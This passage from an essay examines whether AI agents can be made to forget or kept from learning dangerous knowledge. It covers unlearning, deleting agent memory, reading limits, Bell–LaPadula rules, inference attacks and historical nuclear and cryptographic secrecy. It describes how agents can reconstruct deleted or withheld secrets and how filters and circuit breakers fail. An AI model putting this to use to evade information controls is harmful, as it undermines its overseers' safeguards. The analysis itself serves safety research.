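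The paper concludes that developers will need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, however good unlearning becomes. It also concedes that filters have weaknesses. A harmful request can look innocent out of context, and a malicious user may learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

The filtered models in the last section support the basic claim, since they could use a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also found that none of their defences, including circuit breaking, withstood a combination of fine-tuning and supplied text.

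One objection is that a user who can explain the missing knowledge already has it. If the prompt has to contain an entire dangerous document, the model adds only its ability to interpret and apply it. That may be valuable to a beginner, but the user still had to find the document. This objection is much weaker when a short, harmless description is enough for the model to work out the rest.

How much this matters depends on the knowledge. Nobody can derive an arbitrary detail, such as a password or the exact line of a flawed program, from general principles, so erasing it could help if the agent can't look it up. Bostrom would call such details data hazards. But an idea hazard, like the tiger, follows from things the model needs to know anyway.

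Li and colleagues suggest combining unlearning with other protections, such as screening DNA orders. The public would get the unlearned model, and approved researchers would get the original. On this view, unlearning only needs to make misuse harder for most users of a model whose weights stay private. *UnUnlearning* is a good argument against treating unlearning as a guarantee, but it does little to weaken this more modest claim.

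### What forgetting would mean for a working agent

All the methods so far change a model's weights. But when the payment agent from the first section discovers that customers can open each other's accounts, its weights don't change. The finding exists as text, first in the agent's context and then in whatever it writes. Editing the weights would only help if the company wanted the agent to forget how access checks work in general, which would make it a worse programmer.

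Clearing the context is easy because it happens when the session ends. It is also complete, unlike editing weights, because the model cannot access text from a closed session. But the model that made the discovery is unchanged, so it may well make the same discovery again when it next reads the same code.

Notes are harder to remove because agents summarise them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in long chat histories, let a memory system extract the key facts, and then deleted the original messages. An attacker who questioned the agent could still recover about 20% of the codes from the summaries, roughly the same as with no deletion. When the researchers also rewrote, redacted or dropped the affected summaries, the attacker could recover none. These deletion tests used only 50 histories, and a random code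 is much easier to search for than an idea an agent has put into its own words.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret and then lost the original record with otherwise identical agents that had never seen it. A single question recovered the secret from about two thirds of the first group and none of the second. This is hardly surprising, because the summary that survived was a word-for-word copy. In a second, more informative experiment, the secret no longer existed anywhere as a whole, but its parts survived in separate records, along with the rule for combining them. Three models put it back together in 62% to 99% of cases.

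In these tests, the researchers solved the problem by tracing every summary to its sources and rebuilding any summary that drew on the deleted record. They could do this because they had kept a perfect log of where everything came from. Real systems seldom have one, and a detailed history of who copied a dangerous finding can itself preserve the finding.

Saleh and colleagues also tested a filter that stops an agent from saving a deleted secret again. The filter stores a keyed hash of the secret rather than the secret itself. This hash is a kind of fingerprint, and nobody can test guesses against it without a secret key. But the filter only recognises exact copies. If "Customers can open each other's accounts" had been deleted, the agent could still save the same flaw as "the account page never checks who is asking".

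Deleted facts can resurface even in a model designed to keep its facts outside its weights. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) examines a system that looks up facts in an external database. After a deletion, the model almost never gave the old answer with the database switched off, so its weights held practically none of the deleted information. With the database on, near-duplicate entries still led the model to the deleted answer 13.6% of the time in one version of the test. This is still much easier to fix than a fact stored somewhere in billions of weights, because people can search a database and correct what they find.

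Deleting the text of a finding may not remove its effect on an agent. Suppose the payment agent also saved a general procedure for swapping customer numbers whenever it tests an account page. Deleting every mention of the flaw would leave this procedure in place, and another agent that followed it would soon find the flaw. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish readable traces of information from traces that influence later decisions or let someone reconstruct the original. They found no study that removes all of these traces together and then checks whether the information returns after later updates.

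In one study from their survey, researchers deleted chosen medical facts from a question-answering agent's memory and also trained its model's weights to forget them. Afterwards, the agent's searches never returned a deleted entry, but it still answered 73% of the questions about those facts correctly. It probably knew or could infer many of the answers from the rest of its medical knowledge.

If the developer trains the next version on transcripts of the agent's work, the finding may move into the weights, where current methods may only hide it. Leaving a transcript out of the training data is easier and more reliable, but someone has to flag it in time. Deeb and Roger's experiment with birthdays offers some hope for a developer who notices late, since the model also learned those facts through fine-tuning. But to unlearn the finding, the developer would need a forget set that describes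 it, so somebody would have to keep a written copy. Any models already distilled from the new version, or copies that outsiders have downloaded, would also have to unlearn it.

Deleting transcripts also weakens oversight, because investigators need them after an incident. A company could move them to a restricted archive instead, which preserves the evidence but leaves one more copy to guard.

### The people who have read it

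A company that withdraws a report can delete the copies on its own servers, but it can only ask outside recipients to delete theirs. As Xu and colleagues point out, a recipient's confirmation of deletion doesn't show that the information is gone from the recipient's systems. A backup may restore the file months later.

Knowledge can't be edited out of human readers. Contracts and criminal law can only discourage them from repeating what they know, which suppresses the knowledge without removing it. When software companies want to imitate a rival's product without copying its code, they give the job to engineers who have never seen the code, because they can't make the others forget it.

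Human readers also remember the most useful part of a finding most easily. A programmer who read the payment agent's report may forget the file name and line number, but will probably remember that the account page lacked a check. That is enough to find the flaw again or to look for the same mistake at another company.

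## Can an agent be kept from reading, or working out, what it should not know?

Keeping an agent from reading a dangerous finding avoids the need to make it forget the finding later. The company that runs an agent can control much of what the agent reads, because files, web pages and search results all reach it through tools the company provides.

### Limits on reading during a task

A blocklist is a list of sites or files that the agent's tools refuse to open. It is easy to set up, but it covers only the addresses its makers know about, and people constantly copy, quote and translate web pages, so the same material can appear elsewhere. If the list leaks, it could also draw attention to the material it blocks. An allowlist lets the agent open only approved sources. This is much harder to get around, but a research agent often needs a source that nobody thought of in advance.

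The company could instead scan each page before the agent sees it. Claude Code already does this for planted instructions, and a similar scan could look for dangerous subjects. But the scanner would have to know enough about those subjects to recognise them, so the company would still be running a model with knowledge it wants to keep from the agent.

A restricted database checks who is asking and records each query. Some databases return only totals or averages, not individual records. Trusted research environments limit human researchers in a similar way. Approved users analyse the data on a secured computing site and cannot take it away.

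A company can also divide a job among several agents. Suppose two firms are secretly planning to merge and need a contract translated. One agent translates the clauses about staff and another the clauses about money, and both see the firms only as Company A and Company B. Neither needs the real names to translate well. The pieces must still be assembled and the names restored, and it is safest to have a person or a simple program do this rather than another agent.

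Telling an agent to ignore what it shouldn't know may be less reliable than withholding that information, though it would be easier. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) examines a similar situation, in which models play a character in a story. The models saw the whole scene, and events the character could not have seen or heard affected the character's answers. Asking the models to list what the character could perceive before answering worked only when the list was right, and six models listed speech that was out of earshot as heard in 39% to 93% of cases.

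Rewriting the scene before the model read it worked much better. The researchers replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." In the open-weight models, this reduced the measured use of forbidden facts from 60.7 percentage points to zero, and the models used permitted facts about as much as before. Deleting the event also stopped the leak, but the character mentioned the observable part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% after the rewrite. A story is much simpler than a research project, and the researchers knew exactly which facts to hide. Still, the experiment suggests that a company should redact a document before an agent reads it, because an instruction to disregard part of it may not work.

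### No read up, no write down

The US Department of Defense had a similar problem in the 1970s, when people with different clearances began to share computers. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a formal set of rules for it, which they first published in 1973. In the Bell–LaPadula model, every file has a level, such as public, secret or top secret, and so does every user or program. Two rules then decide who can do what:

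- No read up: an agent may read a file only if level(agent) ≥ level(file).
- No write down: an agent may write to a file only if level(file) ≥ level(agent).

For an agent working at the secret level, the rules give these results:

| File | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | No |
| Secret | Yes | Yes |
| Top secret | No | Yes |

"No read up" is a learning gate because it keeps the agent from seeing top-secret files. "No write down" is an action check, since the agent may know secrets but can't put them where people without clearance could read them. Real systems add compartments, which are named subjects such as "submarines", and an agent needs clearance for both the level and the subject. Dividing the merger contract between two agents is an informal version of this.

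An agent can't defeat "no write down" by rewording a secret, as it could with the content filters in the last section. The rule ignores content and bars an agent that has read secret files from writing anything to a public place.

This strictness would also stop an agent that has read one secret file from searching the public web, because a search sends the agent's query to somebody else's server, which counts as writing down. The agent could still read copies of public pages that the company had stored.

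Labels also tend to rise over time. In a scheme Clark Weissman introduced in 1969, a file takes on the highest level that its user has open. If someone writing a secret report checks a spelling in a public dictionary, the dictionary becomes secret. An agent's notes could become secret in the same way, until other agents that need its memory can't read most of it. A person can't unread a secret file, but a company can end an agent's session and start a new one at the public level, as long as the new session doesn't inherit the old one's notes.

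The rules also depend on labels staying with the text. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues describe how text can move from a web page into a prompt, then into memory, a search index, a plan, a tool command and finally a file that outsiders can read. If the system loses the label at any step, it no longer has a record that the text is secret.

Organisations sometimes need to release information, so the model allows for trusted subjects, which are people or programs that may write information to a lower security level. The organisation must first establish that they deserve this trust. In the payment company, a trusted subject might be the member of the security staff who decides what to tell customers about the flaw.

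### The open-book test

Limits on what an agent reads matter even if the developer has carefully filtered the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with a test of their filtered models. They took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of dual-use biology papers they had used to build their filter, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each into a multiple-choice question. Each question had to have a single correct answer that an expert would know without the abstract, and had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it.

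The models took the test both closed-book and open-book. In the closed-book version they saw only the question and the possible answers, so the filtered models had to answer without the knowledge that filtering had kept out of their training. In the open-book version they also saw the abstract, and both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. One paragraph of text was enough to make up for what the filtered models had missed in training, at least for questions about that paragraph.

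Models also trained with circuit breaking did badly even when given the abstract, until the team fine-tuned them as well.

The questions were easy by design, and a model only had to find the answer in the abstract. Planning an experiment from a paper would be much harder because it takes background knowledge, some of which the filter had also removed. But the models in this test were small, and a larger one would probably get more out of what it read.

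If a developer filters an agent's training data but gives the agent free use of the internet, the filtering limits only what the agent remembers. The agent can still search for the information that was filtered out, because that information remains on the web.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that this may not add much danger, since a person who wants an easily found fact could search for it without a model. This is a good argument about a person using a chatbot, but it is weaker for an agent that reads hundreds of pages unattended, because the agent may find and combine things that nobody would have searched for. Circuit breaking is also a poor remedy for an agent whose job is biology, since the agent would struggle with the papers it is supposed to use.

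### The fifth salary

Blocking a page doesn't help if the agent can work out what is on it. Database security specialists call this the inference problem.

Suppose a firm's database refuses any question about one person's pay but will give the average for a group of four or more. An agent asks about a team of five and learns that their average pay is 60,000. It then asks about the four members who have been there for over a year, and learns that their average is 55,000. The newest member's salary is the difference between the two totals:

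(5 × 60,000) − (4 × 55,000) = 300,000 − 220,000 = 80,000

Both questions were within the rules, and neither answer contained the salary. Raising the minimum group size wouldn't help, because the same subtraction works with groups of 100 and 99. The database could log past questions and reject any that overlap too much with them. But two agents could each ask one question and compare answers, and someone who already knows what four of the people earn needs only the first question.

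Another remedy is to make the answers slightly wrong. If each average could be off by up to 1,000, the first total could be off by 5,000 and the second by 4,000, so the agent would know only that the salary was between 71,000 and 89,000. The firm's own accountants would get the same inexact figures, so this protection makes the database less useful to everyone.

Documents can also reveal something together that none of them reveals alone, and American rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items for this reason. For example, a military base's canteen orders, a notice about cancelled holidays and the closure of a nearby road might together show that the troops are about to leave, and on which day. Classifying every canteen order would be unreasonable, so officials classify the collection and hope that nobody outside has the patience to rebuild it, but an agent could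 read thousands of such notices in an afternoon.

The Bell–LaPadula rules don't solve this, because they compare the levels of files and don't cover the conclusions an agent draws from them. An agent could read 50 public notices, obey both rules and still work out something that ought to be secret. Similarly, the conclusion that there is a payment flaw is more sensitive than any one file of code. The rules would at least let the agent write the finding into a more restricted folder for the security staff, but somebody would first have to teach the agent to recognise that the finding belongs there.

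### Facts scattered through training data

Inference can also defeat data filtering. A developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave indirect evidence of it, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory methods. In *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein and colleagues, a model inferred from indirect evidence that an unnamed city was Paris.

The team gave five real cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement was enough to identify the city. The fine-tuned model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the other options were dishes from neighbouring countries.

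In the coin experiment, some models had to learn whether a coin came up heads 70% or 80% of the time from documents that each showed a single flip. The researchers could identify the coin from the model's answers for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents.

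The team also put up to 200 of the training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt and had it answer without writing out its reasoning. It did worse on every task and essentially failed with the cities and the coins. This suggests that the models had made the connections during training, where no log would show it. An overseer could read every document in the training set without finding the sentence "City 50337 is Paris".

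But the ability was unreliable. Models could write out simple functions after seeing only inputs and outputs, but struggled with more complicated ones. The team thought models at that time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because that would require much more complex reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave both models, so the ability may grow with scale, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

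Later studies have found similar effects in how models describe themselves and behave. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several of them. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that it wrote insecure code, although no example had said so. Another model, trained only to give birds' 19th-century names, began to behave in general as if it lived in that century. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained to choose the riskier of two options and then called themselves risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns models that use facts from earlier training to explain new examples.

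These experiments make it more plausible that models learn what their training data only imply, but they don't show that a model could rebuild a missing part of science. The closest evidence comes from Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, which regained some of their missing ability with viruses after further training on proteins unrelated to viruses.

A working agent can work out hidden facts more easily than the models in these experiments, because it can reason in writing and use tools. Given the distances to City 50337, it could write a short program to find the point on the globe that fits them best, then look that point up on a map. It could probably identify Company A in the merger contract too, if the clauses mention the firm's revenue and where its factories are. Replacing names with placeholders is therefore weaker protection than it looks, though a program or a written argument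 does leave a record that a monitor can check.

### Knowing that an answer exists

An agent may be able to work out withheld knowledge just from being told that it exists. Researchers normally choose between many problems without knowing which ones they can solve. Once they learn that somebody has solved one, they know where to focus their effort. The US government tested a related idea with human physicists in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. The most striking example for AI comes from fluid mechanics.

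The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and there was a million-dollar prize for settling a basic question about their solutions. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts how OpenAI came to work on it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems, with a lot of help from AI, and had a breakthrough on August 15. On September 1, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The agents had resolved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first of them started.

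The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. Willison estimates that the whole effort, at 300 billion tokens, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. He also quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who has observed something similar in security, where the rumour of a bug is now enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

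It is hard to say how much the rumour contributed. OpenAI also gave its model's sudden improvement as a reason for the attempt, so it might have tried soon anyway. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. A rumour also can't make a problem easy, and the agents did not settle P versus NP, another open Millennium problem.

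Other near-simultaneous discoveries look less like a reaction to news. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes two papers that reached the same result in July 2026 and went online as preprints three hours apart. The problem was to encrypt a message so that nobody could split it into two usable copies. Seyoon Ragavan, a student at MIT, had failed to solve it a couple of years earlier. This time he had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra work in two-hour stretches and redirected it in between. Two professors in California gave the problem to the same model through their own system.

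The two efforts weren't fully independent, because Ragavan and one of the professors had heard the question at the same institute that month. Both efforts also used the same model, but access to the same model makes rediscovery more likely in general. When a developer releases a model that can solve a problem, every customer who thinks to ask can get the solution.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the techniques look similar, although Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger result. 张 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the releases came about four hours apart and that the proofs differ at some key steps. The releases show that two competitors had reached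 the same advance by partly different routes, though not when each found its proof, since either could have been holding one back.

The same can happen with dangerous knowledge, as when OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in cryptography. Smaller groups can find weaknesses too. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes agents that generated and tested possible attacks before a researcher reviewed them. Eight published cryptographic designs failed at their stated settings or fell short of what their designers had claimed, while three others withstood attack. This is only weak evidence that a lone researcher could repeat the companies' discoveries, because the eight designs failed in how they used the mathematics, whereas the companies found weaknesses in the mathematics itself.

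If knowing that an answer exists is a useful clue, a gate on learning has to hide the existence of secrets as well as their content. An agent that gets "access denied" when it asks about a subject learns that there is something to find. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a property that rules this out, called noninterference, which requires that a user without clearance see exactly the same thing whatever secret information goes into the system. A database could meet this standard by returning "no results" for secret records and nonexistent ones alike. An order to stay away from certain problems can't meet it, because the order has to name the problems.

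### What is delay worth?

Keeping something from an agent can be useful even if others will find it anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI point out in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", yet they are withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries. This is consistent if their aim is to gain time, because a secret only has to last until people have dealt with the weakness. For the companies' own systems, that means until the middle of 2027, or sooner for critical ones.

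A simple model shows when the time gained is likely to be enough. Suppose that N groups are able to find a weakness and would misuse or publish it. Each would take m months on average, with the same chance of success in every month. If they work independently, the chance that none of them has found it after t months is

P = e^(−N·t/m)

The table assumes that each group would take two years on average. Seven months is roughly the time from the joint statement to the end of June 2027, and 49 months runs to the start of 2031, the date American and British authorities had been aiming for.

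| Groups | Average time until the first success | Chance the secret lasts 7 months | Chance it lasts 49 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 75% | 13% |
| 3 | 8 months | 42% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 5% | almost none |

The number of groups and the two years are invented, so only the pattern matters. Secrecy is useful when the repair is quick and few groups could work out the secret. It can't protect a migration that takes four years. With three groups working, a hint that halved the time each needed would cut the secret's chance of lasting seven months from 42% to 17%.

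The public warnings about cryptography had to give some hints, and these were arguably more specific than the rumour that started OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. But the rumours that Basu and Sabin reported were already circulating, so a good warning may have been worth the extra hint because it shortens the time needed for repair.

The model probably understates how well secrecy works in one respect, because rediscovery only does harm if the finder misuses the knowledge or lets it out. When OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses, both reported them to the government. The groups that would cause harm may be fewer and less capable. A state could easily afford a $6.5 million search, but most criminals could not. Publishing the method would give it to all these groups at once.

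In another respect the model is too optimistic, because the groups aren't really independent. They read the same news and often use the same AI models, so one new release could make the discovery possible for all of them in the same week. A developer can delay that by holding back its new model or training it to refuse such work, but only until someone else releases an equally good one.

Delay is less valuable when nobody can use the time to fix the problem. The payment company needs only a few days to repair its software, so a rule that keeps other agents from reading the finding until then has a good chance of working. For some dangerous knowledge in biology, there may be no fix. Each year without misuse would still be worth having, but the knowledge would have to stay secret indefinitely while the agents looking for it keep getting better.

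## What has secrecy in nuclear and cryptographic research achieved?

Since the 1940s, the US government has tried to keep dangerous knowledge from people capable of discovering it themselves. Some of those secrets are now public, so we can see how long the secrecy lasted and what its drawbacks were.

### Clearances, need-to-know and compartments

A clearance is an official judgement that the government can trust someone with secrets up to a given level. The US government investigates applicants' pasts and has them sign an agreement not to disclose what they learn. To read a particular secret at that level, the holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their job requires the information. Only people on an approved list may enter the compartments that hold the most sensitive subjects. The Bell–LaPadula rules in the last section formalize these customs. The agreement works like an action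 check, whereas need-to-know and compartments limit what people learn.

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. His rule was that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Most of the people at the project's uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

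The physicist Richard Feynman described two problems caused by secrecy. Workers at Oak Ridge didn't know enough to recognise that the way they were storing uranium risked an accidental chain reaction. Feynman could explain the danger to them only because the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise. At Los Alamos, young technicians ran calculations without knowing what they were for, and finished three problems in nine months. Once Feynman had permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. This is one man's recollection, and some of the improvement came from running several problems at once, but the technicians worked out many of the better methods themselves after learning the purpose.

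Agencies can also share too much. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks put part of the blame on agencies that had kept information from each other. The government then gave more of its staff access to many of its files. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army analyst, copied more than 700,000 documents and gave them to WikiLeaks. Manning had a clearance, and the network had few checks on whether an analyst needed all those files.

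### Secret from the moment of creation

Most classified information is secret because an official has decided that it should be. Nuclear weapons information in the United States is secret by default. Congress established this rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the 1954 Act that replaced it. The legal name for this information is Restricted Data. According to the definition in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it means all data about any of three subjects:

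- how to design, make or use atomic weapons
- how to produce special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
- how to use that material to produce energy.

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* defines "design" to include research and development data as well as plans and blueprints.

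The definition of Restricted Data does not mention who produced the data or why, so officials have taken it to cover a private citizen's own ideas from the moment they arise, a doctrine known as "born secret". This makes Restricted Data the closest legal precedent for knowledge that an AI agent produces unasked. Ordinarily, an official reads and judges information before classifying it, but Restricted Data is defined by subject, so the rule can apply to a finding that nobody has requested or read.

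Under the Act, a person who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States faces up to ten years in prison, and one who intends the injury faces up to life. Acquiring the data with that intent is also a crime, which makes this a rare example of a law against learning something, though it depends on the person's purpose.

A default of secrecy is hard on honest researchers, who need to know what they may say. In the early years, some scientists feared that publishing any finding might break the law, and they asked the government for a detailed list of safe subjects. As Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2162* sets out, officials must keep Restricted Data under continuous review and release what they can "without undue risk", but at first they rarely did so.

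The government later tried a softer rule for some research on separating isotopes, a step in making nuclear fuel or weapons material. Scientists could work openly on certain new methods until their results showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities. One historian of classification described such information as secret from adolescence instead of birth. A similar rule for an agent might be more practical than making a whole subject secret, because a reviewer would have a result to assess, but somebody would still have to notice when the agent's results reached the threshold.

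### The Progressive case

The best-known test of the doctrine began in 1978, when *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, asked the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he read public sources, toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewed people who worked there, usually telling them who he was. The department classified some of Morland's questions about plutonium production after a congressman sent them to it.

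Morland pieced together the general design of a hydrogen bomb from all this. A draft reached George Rathjens, a professor at MIT who had for years challenged graduate students to do the same, without any of them succeeding. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors refused, he sent the draft to the department. The editors themselves later sent the department a final version for comment.

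In March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop publication. Its lawyers argued that the article contained Restricted Data, so it did not matter that Morland had written it himself from unclassified material. The magazine's lawyers replied that the information was already public and that the Constitution protected the right to publish it. Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine might lead to nuclear war, which would leave nobody with any rights.

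The magazine's lawyers got clearances to read the secret evidence, but they weren't allowed to discuss it with their clients. Morland and the editors turned down clearances of their own, because they would have had to sign agreements that prevented them from publishing what they had found out independently.

The lawsuit also revealed information. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that sworn statements by government witnesses had in effect confirmed that Morland was right, which readers could not otherwise have known. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with detailed weapons information on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it had ended up after officials declassified it by mistake. Warren ruled that the mistake did not make the report public.

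Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator describing how much he had worked out from public sources. He had not seen Morland's article. The government got a court order to stop one newspaper from printing the letter, but another printed it on September 16. The government dropped both cases, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, after a six-month ban.

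No higher court ruled on the matter, and the Justice Department later announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the articles. Warren's order came too early in the case to settle whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they are conceived, or whether facts that are public separately can become secret once someone combines them, and both questions remain open. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1971 that the government could not stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but those documents were about the past and contained no weapons designs.

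Morland worked much as a research agent does, reading widely, asking questions and combining the answers. No single source gave him anything the government would have gone to court over.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The government already had evidence that skilled outsiders could design an atomic bomb without access to secrets. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to test whether a small country with a few good physicists could do it. The laboratory hired two young men with new physics doctorates and no experience of weapons work. A third joined after one of them left.

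The physicists could read anything in the open literature, but the laboratory gave them no classified information or help with the design. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts worked out what the result would have been. The physicists still needed high-level clearances, because their own design would be Restricted Data as soon as they wrote it down.

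They finished after about two and a half years and roughly three person-years of work. They had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb, partly because the easier one would not have shown much. The laboratory's experts judged the design credible, and one of the physicists later recalled being told that it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The government has released the final report only with heavy deletions, so outsiders can't check the assessment.

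The experiment suggests that by the mid-1960s, keeping the basic design of an atomic bomb secret no longer offered much protection against a determined country. But the physicists had some advantages. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, much as OpenAI's researchers had reason to think the Navier–Stokes problem could be solved when they set agents to work on it. The physicists also received expert answers about their imaginary experiments, and they never had to obtain plutonium or build anything.

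Active Site's biology trial had almost the opposite result, as most of its beginners failed. But the beginners had to do hands-on work, whereas the physicists were already experts and only had to produce a design.

### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the US government stop inventors from talking about their own work. A patent application must normally explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to copy it, so the patent office screens every application and sends sensitive ones to a defence agency. If the agency's head decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of order, from one that mainly prevents illegal exports to one that treats the application like any other classified document.

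The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's statistics. The years are the government's fiscal years, which end in September.

| Year | Orders in force at the end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
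| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New secrecy orders rose eightfold in four years, mostly because of the Navy and the Air Force. Orders expire after a year unless an agency renews them, but agencies nearly always do. Over the five years, the government lifted 81 orders, about 0.3% of the total per year. Inventors seldom object. The patent office expects only about five petitions a year asking it to lift an order.

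Most orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for, so their owners have little reason to complain. Private inventors have more reason, and Nestor (2026) points out in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that they get almost no warning, because the list of sensitive subjects is itself classified. The last version that officials released in full, from 1971, included inflatable boats and solar generators. Publishing a current list would help inventors avoid trouble, but it would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

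A secrecy order lets inventors keep their knowledge but bars them from sharing it, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. They can ask for compensation, though a congressional report in 1980 called that right "more illusory than real". The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists a $63,000 settlement in 2015 for a couple who had sued the Air Force over their invention, a defence against heat-seeking missiles. The historian Alex Wellerstein called the case rare, and told Bloomberg News that officials manage secrecy orders to avoid a court ruling on whether the orders are constitutional.

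The screening also depends on the inventor applying for a patent, so someone who simply publishes the idea never goes through it. Nestor argues that a 2013 change in patent law widened this gap, because inventors can now disclose more before filing and still get a patent.

### The attempt to restrain cryptography

For most of the 20th century, the leading cryptographers in the United States worked for the government. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Three researchers at MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, a practical way to do it.

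That summer J. A. Meyer wrote to the professional society for electrical engineers, warning that publishing research on encryption could break the law on arms exports. Journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. The letter frightened universities but also drew far more attention to the research. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on the Phasorphone, a privately invented device for scrambling telephone calls. Its inventors went to the press, and the NSA withdrew the order within months.

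The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, considered asking Congress for a law that would do for cryptography what the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear weapons. This looked politically hopeless, so he settled for voluntary review. Researchers would send their papers to the agency before publication and could refuse any changes it requested. Hellman pointed out that a researcher could still describe a result in a public talk, even if no journal would print it.

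The arrangement lasted about a decade. It ended as the field grew and businesses began to need encryption, which left too many researchers outside the small group that had agreed to cooperate. Steven Aftergood, who spent years tracking government secrecy, thought it was the best compromise anyone had found. OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar approach in 2026 when they told the government about cryptographic weaknesses and consulted it on what to publish. Such an arrangement is easier to maintain with two companies than with a whole academic field.

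The government had more lasting influence through research grants and technical standards, but it also kept using export law. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the matter. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which was legal to export because it was on paper. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code and won in the lower courts, but the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

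Those export rules left a security weakness that lasted long after the rules had changed. To sell software abroad in the 1990s, American companies built in deliberately weak encryption, and some of it stayed in use. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many websites and browsers into falling back on it.

### How long did the secrets last?

The secrecy around the atomic bomb failed through theft as well as through independent discovery, which is the usual test of a secret. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design, which Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on. Fuchs had worked at Los Alamos with official approval and needed to know much of what he gave away. A gate on learning can't prevent leaks by someone whose job requires knowing the secret.

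The hydrogen bomb is a better test of rediscovery, because British police arrested Fuchs in 1950, before American scientists had the idea that made the bomb work. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same general kind three years after the Americans, though historians still disagree about how much Soviet scientists learned from spies or fallout.

In cryptography, there are two cases of outside researchers reinventing secret work with no known spying. British government mathematicians invented public-key cryptography before anyone at Stanford or MIT. Clifford Cocks worked out what was essentially RSA in 1973, and his employer, the intelligence agency GCHQ, kept it secret until 1997. By then the public version had been in use for years.

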